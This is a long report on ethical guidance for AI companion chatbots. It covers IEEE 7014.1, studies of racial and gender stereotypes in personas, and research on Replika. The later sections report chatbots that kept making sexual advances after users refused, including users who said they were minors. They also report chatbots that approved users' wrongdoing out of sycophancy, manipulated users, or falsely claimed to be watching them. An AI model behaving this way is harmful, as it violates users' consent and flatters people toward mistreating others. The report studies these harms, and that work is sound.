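The final document contains 29 recommendations, which apply from the first idea for a product to its decommissioning. McStay, his lab and Laffer have publicly described what the recommendations cover but have quoted little of the wording. Besides bias, intimate interaction and unhealthy relationships, the recommendations cover deception, manipulation, sycophancy, privacy, the protection of children, mental-health crises and "ghostbots", chatbots that imitate dead people.

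#### Bias and cultural fairness

Stereotypes get the least attention in these accounts. The lab puts "bias and cultural fairness" at the end of its list of topics, with privacy and fiduciary responsibility, and summarises what developers should do as "address bias".

"Bias" here can mean treating some users worse than others or stereotyping a group. A companion shows the first kind if it misreads sadness more often in some accents than in others. The Japanese girlfriend persona that says Japanese women are brought up to please shows the second, though it may treat its own user well. A developer could make its system equally accurate for every accent and still release that persona.

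The standard may say little about bias partly because of how its chair sorts the problems. In a guest post for Responsible AI UK, McStay and Bakir separate general concerns about AI, such as bias, privacy and energy use, from concerns specific to emulated empathy, such as addiction, deception and psychological dependency. If bias is a general problem, a standard for companions can leave most of it to other documents. But personas don't fit this division well. A general test of a language model may not show how the model behaves when it plays a girlfriend of a particular race for several months, and few products other than companions use a model this way.

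#### The normalising of harm

IEEE 7014.1 partly restores the norms clause that disappeared in 2019. McStay writes that its section on intimate and sexual interaction covers consent, age verification, the misuse of deepfakes and "the normalizing of harm". Harm and consent are a better basis for such a clause than the taboos mentioned in 2017.

This recommendation appears in a section on intimacy, which probably limits what it covers. The companion that excused a man for reading his partner's messages said nothing sexual, so the recommendations on sycophancy fit that case better. They would not help if the companion had suggested that he look at her phone, because that would be bad advice without flattery.

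In their white paper, Bakir and McStay make a broader argument about norms, which they take from the philosopher Mlonyeni. A companion that adapts to its users learns to reflect their emotional attitudes back to them, and they mistake this for someone else independently sharing their feelings. Mlonyeni calls this an "emotional bubble" and expects it to make users worse at dealing with people who feel differently. Users would also stop working out with others what is right, because they would think they had already done so.

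If the argument is right, a companion could affect a person's standards without ever recommending anything bad. It is still a conjecture, and the white paper does not measure the effect. The argument also relies on the disputed philosophical claim that shared values are made up of shared emotions, although its first part does not need that claim. A man who hears every evening that his jealousy is reasonable may well become more confident that it is. The effect should be weaker if the companion sometimes disagrees, which gives developers a practical reason to reduce sycophancy.

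#### Unhealthy relationships and dependency

Several of the recommendation titles McStay lists concern the relationship itself, including "emotional entanglement", "exploitative design" and "unhealthy relationships". In the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public from negative relationships* (2026), Laffer, who contributed to the document, describes entanglement as a user starting to care for a machine that cannot care in return. He says this can happen even if nobody designed the system to be empathetic, and that companions must not become "a complete replacement for human relationships".

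That phrase is Laffer's, not the document's. Such a limit would be very lenient on developers, because a woman who has stopped seeing all her friends but still phones her sister has not completely replaced human relationships.

Dependency is also different from displacement. One user may be unable to sleep without a goodnight message from his companion and still see his friends as often as before. Another may drift away from her friends without feeling any need for the companion, because evenings at home are easier. The accounts of IEEE 7014.1 cover dependency much more than displacement. This may be because a company can see signs of dependency in its own records, such as very long sessions or distress when the service is down, but can't see there that a friendship has lapsed.

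Bakir and McStay identify lonely people as a group for whom the risks may combine. They cite research suggesting that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in machines, and their draft recommendation on human-like design tells developers to recognise this link. Companion chatbots may therefore most affect people who already have the fewest friends.

### The remedies and whether a developer could build them

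McStay and Laffer describe several design remedies. All of them are possible to build, but some would be much easier to check than others.

| Remedy | What an assessor could check before release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explain weak empathy when a user first signs up | Whether the explanation appears and is easy to understand | Users may skip it |
| Repeat the explanation during long sessions | Whether it appears on time | Choosing the interval |
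| Flag replies that simulate support | Whether sympathetic replies carry the flag | Deciding which replies count |
| Detect early signs of dependency | Whether the product has a detector | Agreeing on the signs |
| Steer distressed users towards human help | Replies to test messages from an invented user in distress | Recognising distress that users express indirectly |
| Build in features that limit overuse | Whether the limits work | Deciding how much use is too much |
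| Exclude adult material for children, as appropriate | Replies to test accounts with a child's age | Establishing users' real ages |

Laffer's university quotes the document at any length only on the last of these. For young users, the document recommends excluding "graphic violence, sexually explicit content, erotic role play, and other adult material". A developer can turn that list into a filter and a set of tests.

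None of the three clauses seems that precise. Guidance on dependency and overuse comes closest, and a developer could start work on it at once. To address stereotypes, a developer would have to devise its own test. To address unethical norms, it would have to write its own list of conduct that a companion should not endorse, and people will disagree about what belongs on the list beyond the most serious crimes.

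The most precise remedies for adults are the explanations at sign-up and during long sessions, which address confusion between weak and strong empathy. They may help indirectly with the three concerns, if people who remember they are talking to software give its opinions less weight. But Laffer thinks "just saying 'this is AI'" is often not enough, and wants the whole design to make clear that the partner is synthetic.

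Respect for intimate data, another of the document's aims, conflicts with detecting dependency. To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor when they talk to their companion and perhaps what they say. Counting hours without reading messages would be less intrusive, but hours alone are a poor guide, because someone who uses the system to write a novel may spend as long on it as someone who has no one else to talk to.

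The lab's summary also recommends that developers design for wellbeing and not for "time-on-app". Although this wording is general, an assessor could check it against company records. Companies choose which measures to improve when they train a model or compare two versions of a product, and they keep records of those choices. An assessor with access to these records could find out, without interviewing users, whether a company picked the version of its companion that kept users talking longest. But a company has no duty to show the records to anyone merely because the IEEE has published a recommendation.

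### Standards for robots and children

On 4 June 2026, eight days before IEEE 7014.1 came out, the IEEE authorised P7027, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*. The project is about robots that have repeated social contact with people in homes, schools and care, and it names two of the three concerns more directly than IEEE 7014.1 does. Its scope lists "normative shaping", "moral delegation" (presumably letting a machine decide what is right) and "social displacement or substitution of human relationships", but not stereotypes.

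The scope does not limit normative shaping to sex or intimacy. If the final text follows it, the guidance would cover a household robot that reassured the man about spying on his partner, but the equivalent part of IEEE 7014.1 might not cover a chatbot on his phone that said the same thing. This difference is hard to justify, because the advice matters in that exchange, not whether it comes from a robot or a phone.

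P7027 may turn out to cover some chatbots. It applies to systems with "physical embodiment", which should rule out chatbots, but the only software agents it excludes are those "without sustained social interaction capabilities", which companion chatbots have. It also counts "vocal expression" as a form of embodiment, so the maker of a talking companion in a smart speaker could not be sure whether P7027 applies. The working group, led by Sara Filipcic, has time to settle this. If it takes as long as the IEEE 7014.1 group did, its document will appear in late 2028.

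A standard may take longer to finish. The IEEE authorised P7008, a standard on ethical "nudges" by robots and other intelligent systems, in June 2017 and still lists it as an active project. Companion chatbots nudge their users all the time, so a finished P7008 would have been useful in writing IEEE 7014.1.

IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, which lists the projects the parent committee oversees, also includes P2089.4, on AI systems that affect children. The project's chair, Beckett LeClair, has an address at the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Unlike IEEE 7014.1 and P7027, P2089.4 is to be a standard in the strict sense. It can therefore contain requirements with "shall", so the guidance for children may be firmer than the guidance for adults.

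Other standards bodies have published related texts. The British Standards Institution first issued BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016. It treats deception and addiction as hazards that designers should assess, much as they assess the risk of injury. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but it is not about users' relationships with them. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards to support the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI.

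### Arguments about soft law

Members of the parent group had raised the danger of whitewashing, which applies even more to a recommended practice. A company could add the explanation of weak empathy to its sign-up page, ignore the advice on overuse because it would reduce revenue, and tell customers that it follows IEEE guidance. The lab promotes the document to developers as a way to reduce "legal and reputational risk". That is an honest selling point, but it is also why a company might care more about claiming to follow the guidance than about making the recommended changes.

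Some legal scholars doubt that anyone, including a legislature, can set the necessary limits in advance. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a chatbot's human-like qualities come mainly from language, so they often arise without any decision by the developer. A chatbot also needs some human likeness to be a companion at all. Benefits and harms presumably both grow with the degree of likeness, so there is no obvious point at which to set a limit.

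Teo and colleagues add that some users become vulnerable only through the relationship. A law can protect children or people with a diagnosed illness because these groups are identifiable beforehand. It has no such way to protect a healthy man of 40 who starts using a companion after a divorce and within a year talks to nobody else. Their argument is mainly about law, especially the AI Act, but the same problem affects a standard that developers apply before release. They think companions need their own theory of harm, which would also examine how firms make money from intimate relationships. If they are right, advice to designers leaves out the people who choose the business model.

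*Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards rather than relying on a standard alone. McStay's reasons for wanting a standard are practical. In the 2024 interview he observed that some governments have no intention of passing detailed laws on AI, so in their countries the alternative to soft law may be no guidance. Elsewhere, a standard can give regulators a text to refer to while they work out their own rules.

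He also thinks definitions are a bigger problem for statutes. When the British government proposed to restrict "intimate functionality" in chatbots for under-18s, it did not define the term. McStay argues that a narrow definition, limited to sexual role-play, would not cover teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. With a broad one, the law would have to define empathic design, and a well-funded developer could easily argue that its product fell just outside that definition. He recommends that regulators start from the IEEE's definition of emulated empathy, since adopting existing work is quicker than defining intimacy from scratch.

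The argument about speed is convincing, but even if a regulator borrows a definition, the same well-funded developer can dispute what counts as emulated empathy or an early sign of dependency once a recommendation becomes binding. The notice at sign-up would be much easier to defend in such a dispute than the advice on unhealthy relationships.

One advantage of a standard is that it can address harms that emerge over time by describing what a company should keep doing, without listing every bad outcome. Bakir and McStay call for "ongoing testing and scrutiny" of relationships between people and their AI partners because these can develop in unexpected ways. A company that did this might notice the divorced man's growing isolation, even though nobody could have predicted it when he signed up. The company would still have to decide how to respond, and whether to accept losing his subscription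 if he needed to use the product less.

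## Tests of companion personas for racial and gender stereotypes

Stereotypes are the easiest of the three concerns to test for. Testers can compare the answers of personas that differ only in one trait, such as race, and attribute any consistent difference to that trait. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) describes a simple test of this kind, in which ChatGPT responded to four prompts about a character ten times for each gender. The men's goals were often career success and leadership, while one woman chose a car to suit "family and adventure needs".

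A companion chatbot is a harder case because it plays the character itself. Researchers have tested companion personas by race and gender, and have also examined finished apps. Some results are the opposite of what the stereotypes would predict.

### Race, aggression and submissiveness

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, gave personality questionnaires to three language models playing people of different races. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and two that anyone can download, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. Each instruction specified a race, gender, income level and age, but didn't describe a personality. Combining five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands gave 300 personas, and each persona answered every questionnaire three times.

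The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire has 29 statements, such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back". The Submissive Behaviour Scale has 16, such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to". The persona rates each statement from 1 to 5, so totals run from 29 to 145 for aggression and from 16 to 80 for submissiveness. The researchers chose these two traits because American stereotypes portray Black and Indigenous people as aggressive, and Asian people and women as submissive.

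The table shows how many points higher or lower a male persona of each race scored than a white male persona of the same age and income. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Male persona | Aggression: GPT-5-nano | Aggression: Ministral | Aggression: Qwen | Submissiveness: GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness: Ministral | Submissiveness: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
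| Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | +1.5* | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Black | +1.1* | +21.3 | +7.7 | −0.8* | +3.4 | −0.2* |
| Hispanic | −0.2* | +24.6 | +9.5 | +0.8* | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | +3.0* | +32.5 | +10.3 | +0.2* | +7.2 | +3.3 |

All three models made Asian personas more submissive. The gap amounts to about three-quarters of a point per question in Ministral and about a third of a point in the other two. The study's figures imply similar gaps between Asian and white women: 3.8 points in GPT-5-nano, 10.2 in Ministral and 4.9 in Qwen. The invented Japanese girlfriend who says that Japanese women are brought up to please therefore exaggerates a tendency of real models.

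Aggression results differed between the models. Ministral's and Qwen's results matched the stereotypes, while in GPT-5-nano the only clear racial difference was that Asian personas were less aggressive. A user who moved a persona to an app that uses a different model could therefore get a noticeably different character. Ministral's large gaps come mainly from its unusually mild white personas, which averaged 76 points, compared with 94 and 97 in the other models. Indigenous personas scored between 103 and 108 in all three.

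Gender and class had more consistent effects than race. Female personas were less aggressive and more submissive than male ones in every model, and poorer personas were both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. GPT-5-nano showed these differences too, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its developer had worked on racial stereotypes in particular. A stereotype clause that mentioned only race and gender would not cover the class differences.

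These are answers to questionnaires, and a persona might behave differently in conversation. The submissiveness scale counts letting people put you down without defending yourself, which is submissive anywhere, but it also counts avoiding eye contact and repeatedly thanking people for small favours, which are ordinary politeness in some cultures. The totals therefore can't be used to tell whether the Asian personas were submissive or only polite. Qwen's aggression scores need particular caution, because two-thirds of their variation came from differences between repeated runs of the same persona.

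### What users expected of a persona's race

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 American users of companion chatbots, who chose a name, race and gender for a persona and then chatted with it. The researchers used two versions of the chatbot without telling participants which was which. One was instructed to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally, and the other to claim no race, even if asked.

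Only one participant preferred the version that played its race. That version produced lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries", and one participant called such references to race "forced". Some participants also thought that the version without a race played their chosen race better, apparently because they had read a race into replies that contained none.

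Several participants expected female personas to be emotional, and one complained that a Black persona did not stand up for itself as a Black person would. Another pointed out that designers should avoid stereotypes, but that "if it's not really stereotyped, it's hard to distinguish" one persona from another. The study had only twelve participants, so it cannot show how common these views are. Most had never given a companion a race before the study, so they were also reacting to an idea the researchers had introduced.

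### Girlfriends, boyfriends and suggestible models

Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, studied gender in romantic personas. They told five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to be the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, and compared each model's answers with those it gave without a persona. All the experiments dealt with abuse, control or submissiveness.

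One experiment adapted the implicit association test, which infers people's biases from how quickly they pair words. The researchers instead counted how often a model linked words such as "timid" or "powerful" to women's or men's names. Larger models were generally more biased. In the largest Llama 3 model, female personas showed the most bias on words about abuse but the least on words about submissiveness.

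In another test, the model named the emotion it associated with situations such as a partner getting upset because dinner was not ready. The largest Llama 3 model chose anger more often as a husband, and hurt or fear more often as a girlfriend. But across all the models, personas did not reliably choose the emotions that people associate with their gender.

The unexpected result came from an experiment on sycophancy. The model judged whether a situation was abusive or controlling after the user had suggested either the right answer or the wrong one. The gap in accuracy between these two conditions shows how easily the user sways the model. The researchers divided each persona's gap by the gap without a persona and subtracted 1. In an invented example, a gap of 20 percentage points without a persona and 40 with the husband persona would give the husband persona a score of 1, meaning that it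 was twice as easily swayed.

In the Llama 3 models, male personas were the most sycophantic and female personas the least, especially on controlling behaviour. Grogan and colleagues had expected female personas to be the most sycophantic. A woman who told her AI boyfriend that it wasn't controlling for her to sulk whenever he saw his friends would thus have been more likely to win his agreement than a man who said the same to his AI girlfriend. The difference may be because developers trained the models not to play submissive women and thought less about submissive men.

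The result is a good reason to test every persona, but it is weak evidence about boyfriend personas in general. Every situation in the test was abusive or controlling, so a model that always answered "controlling" would have seemed impossible to sway. Dividing by the plain model's gap also exaggerates differences when that gap is small. In Llama 2, personas were less easily swayed than the plain model, but many refused to answer. The 13-billion-parameter version left 95% of the questions about abuse unanswered when it played a woman, compared with 11% when it had no persona. Both model families are several generations old.

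### What five companion apps show their users

Testing a model outside its app cannot reveal stereotypes in the app's pictures, menus or prices. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for such stereotypes in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They listed more than 130 apps and picked the five most used among those that focus on relationships and let users customise a character.

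In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app, signing up, trying the free features and then paying for a subscription. The others annotated the screen recordings using a fixed list of questions, including whether a character's appearance, default settings or output reinforced stereotypes. After the first round, two people annotated each app independently, then met to compare their answers.

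Most of the study is about manipulative design. Of its 575 annotations, 55 concern stereotypes and erotica, and 32 of those record erotic or objectifying content, mostly in Linky. The other 23 record stereotypes, with nine each in Linky and Paradot, two each in Nomi and Replika, and one in HiWaifu. Linky described a skin colour as "yellow" and showed women in revealing clothes struggling to lift heavy things. Paradot offered few or no body types outside conventional standards of beauty, and charged more for white skin than for any other colour.

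These numbers are not a reliable way to rank the apps, because a larger app has more screens where problems could appear. The test account also belonged to a man looking for women, and Rauh and colleagues note that other settings might produce different content. The annotators disagreed about three of the stereotypes but about none of the erotic content. Assessors applying a stereotype clause would have the same difficulty agreeing, because stereotypes are harder to recognise than nude pictures.

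### How stereotypes get in, and what a developer owes

Stereotypes can enter a companion through its language model's training, the characters the company writes, or users' requests. Developers have a different degree of control over each.

#### Model training

Language models learn stereotypes from human writing, so a persona can be submissive even if nobody decided it should be. The Asian personas in Wang and colleagues' study are a likely example, because three companies trained the models separately.

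A small companion company usually cannot retrain the model it uses, but it can choose between models, add instructions and test the result. Models differ greatly, so the choice is important, and a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes or updates its model. It would be unreasonable to expect no differences at all between personas, but a company should know how large they are and correct the serious ones.

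#### Ready-made characters

In September 2023, Meta introduced AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. The profiles drew wide attention in 2025, when critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut them down.

A company has the most responsibility here because it decides what the character is like. Checking is also cheap, since a company with 50 characters can pay people from the groups portrayed to read every description and look at the pictures and prices. Human readers are important because Liv might well have passed a test of aggression and submissiveness, as loving fried chicken is neither aggressive nor submissive.

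#### Characters that users make

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters that users had written and shared on Character.AI, and another 1,000 chosen at random. Of the popular characters whose gender was clear, 87% were men or included a man. A quarter of the popular characters' descriptions set up an imbalance of power, often with the character in charge, such as a celebrity who employs the user as his assistant.

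Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found a similar pattern in 2.1 million opening messages. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the task read samples and judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%. They judged the user more feminine in 33% and less feminine in 10%. Both studies examined what creators wrote, so neither shows how the characters behaved in conversation.

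These domineering male personas are very different from the suggestible boyfriend personas that Grogan and colleagues found in Llama 3. A company that tested only its model's default boyfriend persona would learn little about the ones its users were talking to.

A company is least responsible for a character that a user writes himself. If he asks for an obedient girlfriend, he has chosen the obedience, though the company may still set limits. But if he asks only for a Japanese girlfriend, any extra obedience comes from the product, and the company is responsible for it.

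The company's responsibility grows when it shows a character made by a user to other people. Characters on Character.AI are public unless their creator chooses otherwise, and half of the popular ones in Kieserman and colleagues' sample had exchanged more than 28 million messages. At that scale, the platform is much like a publisher. It cannot review every character in advance, but it could review the few thousand most popular and stop recommending those that demean a group. Filtering for forbidden words is not enough. The researchers reported a character described as a paedophile, and it was still on the platform several months later.

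### A worked example

The following test and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know whether its girlfriend persona is more deferential when she is described as Asian. It writes two descriptions of Emma, a 28-year-old nurse from Seattle, that differ only in whether she is Asian or white. It also writes a script of 20 user messages, such as "I've booked us a beach holiday" and "I don't think you should see Katie any more". Because a chatbot's replies vary, the developer runs the script 100 times with each Emma, and a scorer marks every reply as deferential or not.

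On average, the Asian Emma defers in 7.7 of the 20 replies and the white Emma in 6.2, a difference of 1.5. The number of deferential replies per conversation has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 for each Emma. The standard error of the difference, which measures its uncertainty, is √(3²/100 + 3²/100), or about 0.42. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference, from 0.7 to 2.3.

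The developer allows a difference of one reply in 20. The interval includes values above and below 1, so Emma has neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. The developer therefore runs the script 400 times with each Emma. The averages and spread stay the same, but the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 1.9, so Emma fails.

A product should pass only when the whole interval is within the limit. If it passed unless the test proved that there was a difference, small tests would give companies the best chance of passing. With only ten conversations for each Emma, the same averages would give an interval from about −1.3 to 4.3, which includes zero, so Emma would pass.

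Several steps depend on judgement, starting with the choice to measure deference. The developer could have chosen aggression, or the resilience that *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* found in ChatGPT's non-binary characters, a flattering trait but still a stereotype. The confidence interval covers only the variation between runs, and a different set of 20 messages might have produced a different gap. Testing more traits helps, but at this confidence level about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues adjusted their results for this.

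The scorer has to decide whether "A beach holiday sounds perfect!" is deferential or just enthusiastic. Someone who knows that Emma is Asian may see deference in a reply that would seem cheerful from a white woman, much as the interviewees inferred a race from replies that didn't indicate one. The developer should therefore remove any mention of race before scoring. Using a language model as the scorer does not avoid the problem, because it may have learned the same stereotype.

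The limit of one reply is the most arbitrary choice, since nobody knows how many extra deferential replies cause harm. One solution is to change an irrelevant detail, such as Emma's home town, and require that changing race make no more difference than changing that detail. The advice on bias in IEEE 7014.1, as its supporters summarise it, leaves all these decisions to the developer.

### When users want race to make a difference

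Some users want a persona's race to affect how it behaves. Most of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed created companions of their own race, and one Asian participant said they would rather have an Asian father persona comfort them after an upsetting day. A companion that behaves the same whatever its race cannot offer this, and its supposedly neutral behaviour will probably match the majority's.

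Users may also choose a character's personality, including one that fits a stereotype. Lee and Joseph point out that the difficult boyfriends on Character.AI closely resemble those in romance fiction. Critics have said that the genre reinforces gender roles, but some feminist scholars think it can also challenge them. A woman who creates a ruthless mafia boss for herself knows what she is getting, and nobody would require a novelist to remove such a character.

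These are good reasons to allow many kinds of persona, but they do not justify making Emma deferential when nobody asked for it. A user who wants a deferential girlfriend can ask for one of any race, and he loses nothing if Asian personas are not deferential by default. The test does not restrict his choice, because any personality he requested would appear in both descriptions. His satisfaction is also not enough to justify a stereotype about people who have no say in the conversation.

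The acceptable amount of difference should depend on the trait. The Asian Emma's user may want her to mention Lunar New Year more often. But deference and aggression affect who gives way to whom, and there is little reason for race to change that. Cultural details can still add up to a caricature, as they did with Liv, and members of a group may not want them. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used standard American English, and some called the imitation of their own speech "a mockery".

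### Whether users' own attitudes change

None of these studies shows that a companion's stereotypes change what its users believe. Grogan and colleagues tested only models, Rauh and colleagues annotated screens and user reviews, and the interviews recorded reactions to a single session. The evidence is therefore stronger for guidance that companions should not portray groups in stereotyped ways than for guidance that they should not "reinforce" stereotypes.

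Other chatbots seem able to change attitudes. In *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025), people worked with a chatbot that presented itself as having a mental illness. Those who did tasks with it in real time tended to see it as capable, contrary to a common stereotype of people with such illnesses. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people agreed more with a news story about immigration that contradicted their views when a chatbot presented it than when they read it on a news website.

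These effects make it plausible that a companion could also strengthen a prejudice, particularly over months of conversation. But both experiments were short, and neither involved a companion or a chatbot that expressed a stereotype unprompted.

A direct test would give some users a stereotyped persona and others an ordinary one for several weeks, and survey both groups' attitudes before and after. But deliberately exposing people to stereotypes would be hard to justify. A company whose persona had failed a test like Emma's could avoid this problem by giving the corrected version to a random half of its users first and comparing the two groups' attitudes a few months later.

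## Records of abuse, harassment and role-play with companions

Four kinds of conversation with a companion could make unethical conduct seem normal, which a norms clause is meant to prevent. The companion may mistreat its user, for instance by insulting her or continuing to flirt after she has said no. It may endorse the user's wrongdoing, for instance by telling a man that reading his partner's messages shows how much he cares. It may tolerate mistreatment, for instance by staying affectionate while a user calls it worthless. It may also role-play wrongdoing with the user, such as a kidnapping.

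A single rule would work badly for abuse, harassment and role-play. A developer can forbid unprompted insults and lose almost nothing, but a ban on all fictional crime would rule out most thrillers. The IEEE's 2017 clause on criminal behaviour and taboo practices did not distinguish between such cases.

### Harmful replies that Replika users posted

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on screenshots of Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. The dataset contains 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the accompanying posts. Two researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts and drew up a list of 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the rest. Its agreement with the human coding of the 2,000 excerpts was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

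| Category | What it includes | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, physical aggression, antisocial acts | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| Misinformation | False claims about the world or about itself | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
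| Verbal abuse and hate | Insults, biased opinions | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging or making light of either | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | Claims to be watching or recording the user | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report percentages of the harmful instances. Harassment and violence made up a third of those, but only a tenth of all the excerpts. That tenth is a poor measure of ordinary use, because people post the conversations that shock or amuse them. Some users also provoked the replies, as in a popular challenge to hand Replika a virtual gun or knife and see what it did. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since the human coders found it in 23% of their random sample, compared with 29% for the whole collection.

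Much of this behaviour has little to do with norms. When a user said that her daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The reply was hurtful, but it wouldn't lead anyone to think that bullying was acceptable. A norms clause broad enough to cover every row of the table would be a general demand for good behaviour.

The study's classification of roles is more useful for drafting guidance. Zhang and colleagues classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful conduct and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing is an "instigator". If the user starts it, a chatbot that joins in or helps is a "facilitator", and one that merely approves or fails to object is an "enabler". For example, Replika was an enabler when a user asked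 whether it was all right to hit his brother with a belt and the chatbot said it was fine with that. Addressing the first two roles requires changes to the model itself, while addressing the last two requires ways to recognise what the user is proposing.

However, the roles don't separate fiction from real life. Most of the physical aggression took place in role-play, so the same row may include both a fight scene one user enjoyed and an attack that horrified another. Zhang and colleagues also left out users' abuse of the chatbot, so their figures don't measure how often Replika tolerated it.

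### Complaints of sexual harassment

Harassment is the clearest case of a companion mistreating its user, because the user has often objected in writing. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 154,315 English Google Play reviews of Replika, from September 2017 to October 2023, for complaints of harassment. They dropped very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to describe harassment, and human readers rejected 240 of these, leaving 800. Apart from a trial sample of 500, nobody checked the reviews GPT-3.5 had not selected, so the true number may be higher.

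Of those 800 reviews, 22% described advances that continued after the user objected, 13% described unwanted exchanges of photos, and 12% described sexual or romantic overtures that led to a request for payment. A review could fall into several categories, and 40% gave too little detail to classify further. Drexel University's press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, misreports the first figure, which represents 177 reviews, as "22% of users", making the problem sound far more common.

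About a tenth of the 800 complaints described safety measures that failed. Users had voted replies down, told the chatbot to stop, or chosen a relationship that should have ruled out romance. One had picked the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Some users who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained, because they had wanted romance but not the aggressive role-play they got.

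Complaints of harassment rose after Replika's avatars began sending selfies in about September 2022. They peaked at just under 3% of a month's reviews, apparently that December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Press coverage came afterwards, so the reviewers were probably not repeating what they had read. After Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika from using Italians' data, the company restricted erotic role-play and complaints fell sharply. The timing suggests that the company's design decisions had a large effect on how much harassment users experienced, though this was not a controlled experiment.

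For part of this period Replika ran on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so neither study shows how often current companions behave this way. An assessor could easily find out by setting up a test account in each relationship setting, refusing an advance in several ways and counting the advances that follow. Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the Drexel research, wants developers to adopt affirmative consent, which would require a companion to get the user's agreement before becoming sexual.

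Such a rule doesn't depend on any theory about norms. Most of the reviewers whose reactions Namvarpour and colleagues describe were disgusted, uncomfortable or angry, so harassment had evidently not come to seem normal to them. People who got used to it would have had less reason to write a review, so the study can't rule out that it came to seem normal to some users. But a companion that ignores a refusal wrongs the user whatever she later thinks about harassment, and it would be better for a standard to state this separately than to rely on a clause about norms.

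### Teenagers' accounts

Refusals matter more when users are still learning how relationships work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about companions that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model judge from the text whether a teenager had probably written each one. The final set had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The researchers did not verify anyone's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of those it should have found.

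The posts described companions as a source of comfort and a place to explore one's identity or rehearse relationships, but also reported what the researchers call role drift, in which a character slides into a romantic or sexual part that the user did not want. Knowing the character was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. The keyword search favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study can't show how common these experiences are among teenagers.

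Role drift can undermine the use of companion chatbots for rehearsal. A shy 15-year-old might use a character to practise telling a friend that he doesn't want to date her. This is useful practice if the character accepts his answer, but if it keeps pressing him, he may learn that refusing is pointless. Some reviewers in the Replika study said that sexual role-play had continued after they told the chatbot they were minors. The study did not measure what users learned from their conversations.

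### Approval of the user's own conduct

The best evidence for a norms clause concerns chatbots' approval of their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people either read a chatbot's replies about a hypothetical conflict or discussed a conflict with a chatbot live. People given a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than people given a non-sycophantic one, by 28% in the hypothetical version and 10% in the live one.

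One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. An assessor could therefore check whether the companion ever brings up how the man's partner would feel when he confesses to reading her messages. The companion could do so kindly, without calling him a bad person.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they actually apologised, and did not test companion chatbots. A companion might have more influence because its user is attached to it, or less because the user has learned to expect its praise. The experiments are still better evidence than any collection of screenshots that a chatbot's approval can affect how someone intends to treat another person.

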